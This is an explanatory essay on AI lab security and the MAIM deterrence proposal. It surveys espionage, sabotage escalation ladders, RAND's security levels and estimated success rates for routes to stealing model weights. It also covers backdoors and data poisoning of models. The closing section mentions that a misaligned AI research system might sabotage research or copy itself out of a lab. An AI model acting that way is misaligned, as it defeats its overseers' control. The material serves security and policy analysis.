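# AI Lab Security and Deterrence That Depends on Watching Rival AI Projects

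## Why does it matter whether rival states can see into an AI lab?

AI lab security is the work of keeping outsiders from stealing, spying on, tampering with or destroying the most advanced AI systems and the facilities that produce them. Foreign intelligence services are the most capable outsiders, and security specialists generally treat them as a threat. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that these services can help the United States and China restrain each other from a reckless AI race, because each country can watch the other's projects and sabotage one that looks too dangerous. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Good lab security undermines MAIM by keeping out the spies it depends on.

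### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. It needs specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was a site at New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Sites like this go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single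 site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

In a training run, chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. The largest runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which takes the figure from that report. The final numbers, called the model weights, make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, all of which a thief would save.

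A lab also has algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. Code and internal documents contain these methods, and staff still remember them when they leave the lab.

These parts are open to quite different attacks from outsiders. Hendrycks and his co-authors, or other strategists, have discussed most of the attacks in the table.

| Part of the project | Can a rival see it from outside? | Can a thief copy it? | How could an attacker spoil it? |
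|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Partly, through sales and shipping records | No, though smugglers can divert them | Sabotage at the factory, induced faults, physical damage |
| Data centre and power supply | Yes, from satellites | No | Attacks on cooling or electricity, missile strikes |
| Training run | Barely | Yes, as far as code and data go | Poisoned data, small errors that leave the model weaker |
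| Model weights | No | Yes | Alteration or deletion |
| Algorithmic secrets | No | Yes, even from memory | Only with difficulty, since the knowledge survives in several places |
| Staff | Partly, through their public and professional lives | No, but a rival can recruit them | Bribery, blackmail, assassination |

Nobody can hide or steal a data centre that uses more electricity than a large city. Model weights are much easier to hide and steal because they fit on a few storage drives and don't show up in photographs. Observers also learn less from the building than its size suggests. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power capacity from cooling equipment and permits, but it cautions that a site may run many jobs at once and need not be dedicated to a single training run.

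### Theft, tampering and destruction

Information security aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. OpenSSF's glossary entry *CIA Triad* gives the definitions used by NIST, the US standards agency. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may see information, integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

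*AI Integrity* (2026) matches each security aim to a threat against an AI developer. Stealing the weights or spying on the lab's plans violates confidentiality. Planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later, violates integrity. Knocking out a data centre violates availability. The categories overlap slightly because NIST's definition of integrity also covers the destruction of information. Deleting the only copy of a model therefore violates both integrity and availability, whereas cutting the power violates only availability because the information remains intact.

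According to the same publication, work on confidentiality is partly done, integrity has had too little attention, and market incentives already protect availability well. The last judgement makes sense for ordinary outages and for hackers who flood a service with traffic, since customers leave a company whose product keeps failing. It is much less convincing for an attack by a state, because customers aren't asking for data centres that can survive a missile.

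A frontier model learns its behaviour from enormous quantities of data, and *AI Integrity* warns that this may make tampering harder to deal with than in conventional software, which a programmer can read line by line.

The word "hardening" can mislead because it covers protection against any of these harms. Encrypting the weights makes them harder to steal but doesn't protect the building from attack. An employee with the right password can still steal the model from a data centre that has been buried to protect it from missiles. It is hard to say whether "hardened" labs are good or bad for peace without specifying what they are hardened against.

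This section also distinguishes between espionage, sabotage and verification. Espionage is finding out what a rival wants to keep hidden. Sabotage is damaging a rival's project, whether by secretly corrupting its training data or by setting off an explosion. Verification is checking that an agreement is being kept, using methods the parties have accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues describe espionage as unilateral information gathering and verification as multilateral. Both can reveal the same fact, such as that a data centre is only serving customers, but a state that consents to an inspection can negotiate what the inspectors see, which it can't do with a spy.

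In practice, espionage and sabotage overlap. An intruder who can read the training code can often change it, and a saboteur needs intelligence to choose a target. Verification is less closely related to either, and it may even require strong security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an agreement under which inspectors monitor inference, the running of a finished model, which would mean monitoring every copy of the model. One promising approach is to confine the weights to a few known buildings, with security strong enough for the other side to confirm that no insider could smuggle a copy out.

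### Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain. Freedman (2021), in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, stresses that a threat's effect depends as much on how the other side perceives it as on what its maker intended. He adds that deterrence can also fail when a state does not realise what its opponent is doing until it is too late. A deterrent threat against secret AI projects would be especially likely to fail in this way.

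Deterrence is usually divided into denial and punishment. Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter of the same volume, defines deterrence by denial as making an attack infeasible or unlikely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment as threatening severe penalties if it happens. For example, the owner of a data centre can keep spare capacity elsewhere so that losing one site changes little, which is denial, while its government can threaten punishment by promising to retaliate. Mazarr reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable, because defences already in place are visible, while an aggressor can convince itself that nobody will carry out a threat. Reassurance, by contrast, makes restraint more attractive.

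The political scientist Karl Mueller applies this scheme to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The chapter is about preventive attack, which means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. A state has to pay for denial up front, and the attacker can still look for whatever weak point remains. Punishment requires knowing whom to punish, which covert tampering may make impossible. Reassurance might include deliberately leaving one's own AI infrastructure open to attack, so that rivals feel they have a remedy if things go wrong. Mueller observes that a state cannot do this and also pursue full protection.

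Mueller asks how the owner of an AI project can deter attacks on it. Under MAIM, by contrast, the threat of such attacks deters states from bidding for AI dominance. A measure that deters attacks on AI projects may therefore weaken the deterrence that MAIM relies on.

Deterrence through vulnerability is modeled on nuclear deterrence. Freedman recounts that in the mid-1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed first strike on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave that opponent unable to retaliate. Each side would then have reason to fear a surprise attack, and perhaps to launch one. The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after such a strike. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 missile launchers protected below ground and 41 submarines carrying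 656 more. He estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to inflict such damage after a surprise attack. When both sides have this ability, the condition is called mutual assured destruction, and neither can win by striking first.

The superpowers later wrote part of this into law with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred both from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the reasoning was that a country without an effective national defence stayed exposed to retaliation and so had good reason not to attack. The treaty lasted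 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Under nuclear deterrence, governments hid and hardened their retaliatory weapons but left their cities exposed, and the theory of the time held that both choices were stabilising. It is not obvious whether an AI data centre is more like the cities or the weapons. It is an expensive asset that its owner would hate to lose, which makes it a plausible hostage, as cities were. But it may also be what threatens the rival.

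### Why a rival's lead might frighten a state

Much of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which does not yet exist. One possible route to it is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which together would do the work of a million researchers. Their argument would hold with a much smaller speedup. If the process made AI development only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a state that began slightly ahead could finish far ahead.

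A rival has two independent reasons to fear this. The leading state might lose control of the system it has built, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the system to invent weapons that neutralise the rival's defences. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, and effective missile defences. Either would weaken the second-strike capability that nuclear deterrence depends on.

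James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks this second fear is exaggerated. He expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. He argues that a disarming first strike would be immensely complex, that the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys and randomised movements. If he is right, losing the AI race would not threaten the survival of a state with a well-arranged nuclear force. But a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose everything may still attack, and Mueller argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress.

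He also raises the possibility that China's leaders do not want to stop American projects at all. They might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to use faster. In that case, Chinese spies would be in American labs mainly to collect research, and shutting them out would deny Beijing some valuable technology but would not hide a danger it was worried about.

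### The locked lab

Suppose an American lab with ordinary security is training a new model in a data centre the size of the one at New Carlisle. Staff discuss their work on a commercial messaging service, and several hundred of them can access the weights. A criminal gang could steal the model, remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with threats such as biological weapons, and distribute copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence is reading the staff's messages, so it knows that the model is a somewhat better version of the lab's existing product and that nobody there is attempting an intelligence recursion.

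The lab then tightens its security. It moves the weights to isolated machines, limits access to a couple of dozen vetted people, and takes their conversations off commercial software. Criminals can no longer steal the model, which benefits everyone, including China. But Beijing can no longer read the staff's messages either. Satellites still show the building and its cooling plant, and analysts can still estimate how much power it could draw, but they cannot tell whether the lab is using its chips to serve customers or to design the next generation of AI. The lab's managers may have been worried only about criminals, but from outside, their precautions look the same as those of a lab with something to hide.

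If tighter security kept China from seeing into a rival's AI lab, China could assume that work was continuing as before, assume the worst and attack while it still could, or ask to send inspectors. The security would also make covert attacks that rely on an insider harder, but it would not stop a missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to protect model weights from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), but they also want the great powers to keep spying on each other's AI projects. These goals are compatible if a lab can keep out rogue actors but not a major intelligence service. In 2025, they thought a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack was enough to spy on most AI companies. A lab that fixes that weakness to keep out rogue actors also makes spying harder for intelligence services.

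## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to work?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a motive to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance and currently have the means to do it. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds has less reason to make such a bid.

### The premises of the argument

A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not its makers kept control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry more about the speed of weapons development than about any particular weapon. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

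Proponents of MAIM also assume that promises would not reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM literature, Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself by training its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. He thinks it might be reluctant to limit itself that much, and that other countries would have little leverage over it once it was dominant.

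How much a state should fear a rival's AI project depends on the gap between their capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading model. Adam Khoja replied in a comment that this was compatible with MAIM. If both governments were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. An intelligence recursion could change that by turning a small lead into a large one.

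Khoja added that stealing a rival's weights is arguably itself a maiming attack, because it narrows the rival's lead. If so, a lab that secures its weights against theft takes away one of the least violent responses available to a worried rival.

Governments must also understand what is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to, because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks. Delaney is less sure about China, where more of the influential people seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could surprise the Chinese government.

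The remaining premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most labs, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the AI race.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these premises that MAIM is already the default. It can begin without a treaty, as long as governments recognise their situation.

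### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a threatening project as an escalation ladder, from mild and hidden acts to violent and open ones. The lowest step is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Next come overt cyberattacks that visibly disrupt a project, and then physical strikes on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

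Delaney's version of the escalation ladder adds unattributed physical sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to damage a site's power connection, and the assassination of leading researchers. Beyond conventional missiles, he lists nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods at the top of the ladder than those at the bottom.

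Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know which measures will work and would rather try the cheap ones first. But some steps are much bigger than others. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles apparently can't deliver a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. American commanders might therefore mistake a conventional attack on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

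### Observation and the four tools

An attacker needs information at every stage. It has to find out that a rival has begun something dangerous, choose a weak point, and learn afterwards whether the damage was enough. The rival also has to believe that someone is watching, or the threat won't deter it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this monitoring is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

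Hendrycks and colleagues sort the tools for stabilising MAIM by what they do and by whether a state can use them alone.

| | One state acting alone | Several states acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Espionage | Verification |
| Disabling a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switch |

A joint off-switch lets the parties to an agreement shut down a project together. Hendrycks and Khoja hope states will start with measures they can take alone and later add others, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They doubt governments would be quick to accept inspections without a strong reason, and expect the threat of sabotage to provide one.

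In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. Governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail, and he thinks the approach needs more research.

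Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with espionage, which avoids the circularity as long as spies can learn enough to make the first threats believable. Their proposal is much less useful to a state that can no longer see inside a rival's labs.

### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, but under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before the rival has used its AI against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption. Scholars of war usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack. By that standard, many maiming attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, and a government would find them harder to justify.

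Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation so likely that neither side dares to strike first. They judge that four are absent for AI: a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They consider the other three uncertain.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | No single development plays the same role |
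| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | Work may be hidden or hard to interpret |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Attackers may disguise themselves |
| Surviving ability to respond | Some weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive |
| Effective response | Retaliation almost certainly does terrible damage | The owner may rebuild or move the project |
| Control | Weapons don't launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape control |
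| Mutual understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution or on the ability to retaliate after an attack. A project ruined by sabotage has failed whether or not its owner learns who was responsible, and the expectation of failure is the deterrent. Khoja's comment suggests that Wildeford and Delaney had partly imagined AI systems attacking each other, whereas MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects.

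This answers the objection about attribution as far as the damage goes. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A lab that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't recognize the warning, and a government that blames the wrong country will draw the wrong lesson. An attacker may have to give up some secrecy for these attacks to work as warnings.

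Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts Cold War logic. He thinks peace held because neither superpower could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of first strikes permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they used the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid, and that MAIM is based on the particular features of AI. It also has the more modest goal of holding off destabilising projects for some years until states can build something more verifiable.

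The long absence of nuclear war is the best-known evidence that mutual vulnerability can keep the peace. If MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, its supporters can't cite that record as evidence that it would work.

### A description and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and his co-authors were predicting MAIM or recommending it. Khoja conceded in his comment that the paper could have been clearer and separated the prediction from the recommendation.

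The descriptive claim is that frontier AI projects are vulnerable now. They need huge concentrations of chips, and major states can watch and cripple the projects. These states also have a reason to do so if a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Schmidt are slightly more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expect MAIM to become the default as governments recognize the possibility.

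The normative claim is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even if developers come to need fewer chips, spread them over more sites, or protect their labs better. Khoja suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power centralised, disclose what it is used for, and refrain from some kinds of hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such restraint to the ABM Treaty.

A government could accept the description but reject the recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do this by promising massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardening its projects against sabotage, and making their progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Khoja agrees that such a strategy is available. He calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because it can protect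 a data centre without physical defences, and he considers it plausible but destabilising.

He also thinks a state could enforce some of the vulnerability by itself, for instance by threatening to maim a project that tries to build a large underground data centre. The state would then be punishing the attempt to escape sabotage, whatever the builders meant to do with their AI.

### Where to draw the line

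Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as their main candidate for a red line. Hendrycks expects such a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because rivals have almost no margin for error once a lab has handed its research over to AI systems. He also expects labs to approach the line gradually, with each model speeding up research a little more than the last, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to do autonomous research, creates a different problem, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Even developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend them after the main training run.

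On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They don't say which projections they mean. The objection about salami slicing, in which a lab advances in steps too small to provoke a response, is harder to answer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering. If so, a foreign government must judge how much humans still direct a lab's research.

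Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but the possibility restrains Russia.

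These examples show that a vague threat can deter. In both, however, the defender would know that something had happened, because the lights would go out or an aircraft would appear on radar. With a recursion, a state could be unsure where its rival thinks the line is, and the rival could be unsure whether anyone has crossed it. More talks between governments could make the line clearer but would do little to help the rival tell whether it had been crossed.

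Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a state can't easily convey a threat against a technology whose characteristics it can't yet picture and for which it has no reliable warning signs. But she thinks threats to the things AI development depends on, such as energy, data centres and advanced chips, may still influence a rival's calculations.

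Abecassis would draw the line at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Restricting these would stop dangerous development much earlier, but some benefits of advanced AI would be lost or delayed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that waiting for a recursion before acting may be too late, and say that the transparency measures they propose could support drawing the line earlier.

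### Would sabotage work?

In an early critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, an argument Mazarr restates. Khoja, by contrast, sees a regime of "few frontier datacenters". Part of this disagreement concerns the aim of the attack. Interrupting one company's largest training run would take a much smaller attack than crippling a country's AI industry, but the interruption would also be easier to recover from.

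Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

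Such delays may not be enough to deter a government. Rehman and his co-authors observe that a government that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs *C*, its government values success at *G*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. A government that cares only about expected gains will go ahead if (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *C*. If success is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter the attempt.

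Real leaders may be more cautious than this. Abecassis notes that a high chance of losing an enormous investment could deter them, though fear of a rival could also make them more reckless. He thinks a state would probably have to add punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI, to make the threat strong enough. MAIM would then no longer be deterrence by denial, and it would be considerably more dangerous.

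Delaney gives two reasons why sabotage might achieve more than Abecassis expects. Computing power is still very centralised. And if China planted hidden faults in American models, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not trust those models with military tasks.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even if a state kept racing despite the threat of sabotage. The threat would force the state to spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. If the state protected its project while refusing demands for transparency, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of hostile intent and could consider stronger measures.

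The last inference is weak, because a lab worried only about criminals might tighten its security in the same way, and companies have ordinary reasons to refuse foreign inspectors.

### Would a government give the order?

Attacking a nuclear-armed country is dangerous even if the attack only targets computers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments today also regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

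Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say states can consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of the bid for dominance.

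Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and argue that a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A state without good intelligence on a rival's lab would seldom have such evidence.

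Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear the opposite failure, in which a government attacks too readily. Because nobody could be sure when a rival was close to a dangerous threshold, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives them some support by listing preventive war among the risks of racing and mentioning carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative.

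Hendrycks and Khoja are right that suspicion would exist anyway. But governments that adopted MAIM as doctrine would also have attack plans ready and a public justification for using them. Whether this makes war more likely depends on what would replace MAIM. Mazarr proposes combining mutual promises not to attack with resilience to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience.

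Delaney's review puts numbers on the dispute. He asks three questions, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- Will China expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence? He says about 70%.
- If so, will China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months? He says about 60%.
- If they do, will the United States back down instead of risking a world war? Again he says about 60%.

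Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% for the descriptive version of MAIM. The three events don't have to be independent, because each estimate is conditional on the earlier events happening. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that Chinese attacks cause a serious delay and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome wouldn't necessarily lead to war, but it includes the paths most likely to do so.

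These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and they depend on how secure the labs are. Delaney's 70% rests partly on his belief that American labs won't be able to stop China from following their technical progress. Better security could lower that figure if China failed to notice the progress, or raise it if China assumed the worst. It would also make it harder for China to cause a six-month delay by cyberattack, leaving the more violent methods that Delaney thinks China is less likely to use.

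## What does it take to secure an AI lab against a rival state?

How hard it would be for Chinese agencies to spy on an American lab or sabotage its models depends on the lab's defences and on how much effort Beijing makes. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) put both on a five-step scale that later standards have kept. They interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They considered only the theft of model weights, not sabotage, outages or the theft of algorithmic secrets, so a rival can't infer from a lab's place on the original scale whether it could ruin a training run.

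### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

Nevo and colleagues divide attackers into five classes by staff, time and money, and define a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation in that class | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login |
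| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while chips are using them, four layers |
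| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

Disloyal employees are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although an employee has far less money and far more access. SL2 isn't designed to stop disloyal employees.

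The same agency can fall into either of the top two classes, depending on how much priority it gives an operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. An SL4 lab might be safe from Chinese intelligence while it is one target among many, but not once Beijing decides the lab is close to superintelligence.

### The routes to the weights

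Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways an attacker might gain access to a model's weights. They range from exploiting software flaws and stolen passwords to doctoring equipment, breaking into buildings and recruiting staff, and most have precedents. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device.

With their experts, they also estimated how likely a single operation would be to succeed by each route. These are some of the results:

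| Route | Crime syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Using a stock of undiscovered software flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
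| Reading secrets from signals that hardware gives off | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

The figures are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about states than about criminals. "Success" means a useful step towards stealing the weights, and several more steps may be needed. For most routes, the experts imagined an ordinary technology company with SL1 security, but for routes around a particular defence, they assumed the company had that defence. Their estimate that a top-priority operation gets into isolated networks more often than not is therefore for networks that really are isolated.

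If an intruder gets in, the size of the weights is an important protection. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage. If a model takes up two terabytes, and hardware at the edge of its storage limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need 23 days to copy it. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

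The same link would carry a 20-page description of a new training method in under a second, and a spy can learn some algorithmic secrets from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's approach to this harder problem. Algorithmic secrets are also valuable. The same RAND study reports that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A lab can divide such knowledge among teams so that few people know all of it, but its researchers then find it harder to work together.

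### From "not possible" to a design for finished models

RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It suggested the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

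Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addressed part of the problem. It describes an SL5 facility for inference that a developer could build today with proven technology. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. It also uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so an attacker who smuggled a malicious file in through an inbound diode couldn't bring the weights out the same way. The design keeps components simple. It uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design does what its specification requires, for the critical components and for the rules that govern traffic between the separate parts.

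This security makes the facility awkward to use, because it has few outside connections, its software is fixed, and few people can enter. RAND recommends such a facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it won't suit most customers.

The design covers trained models but not training, which is harder to lock down because researchers keep changing the code, bringing in new data and running experiments. An intelligence recursion, in which AI systems would rewrite the code, would need the same freedom. A country could therefore build secure inference centres for its armed forces and still develop its next model in a lab that foreign spies can get into.

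### A draft standard for the whole lab

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers training and research. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data centre companies. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. In *Security*, an early talk about the project, Thiergart (2025) gave the goal as three years, so the date has moved little.

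The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, which is also the kind of project that supporters of MAIM most want rivals to be able to see and disrupt. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the security might not be ready before the work it is meant to protect begins.

Their lab would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. "Weight enclaves" within that network would hold the weights and the machines that train and run the models. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other defence failed, and larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. AI systems doing research would run their experiments elsewhere on the network. The draft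 treats these systems as possible insider threats too, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to prevent theft and also sabotage, which RAND did not attempt in 2024. Their rules would require staff to quarantine outside data until software and human reviewers had checked it for poisoning. But they acknowledge in the draft that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. A lab could therefore follow all of the rules and still be vulnerable to data poisoning, one of the subtler maiming attacks.

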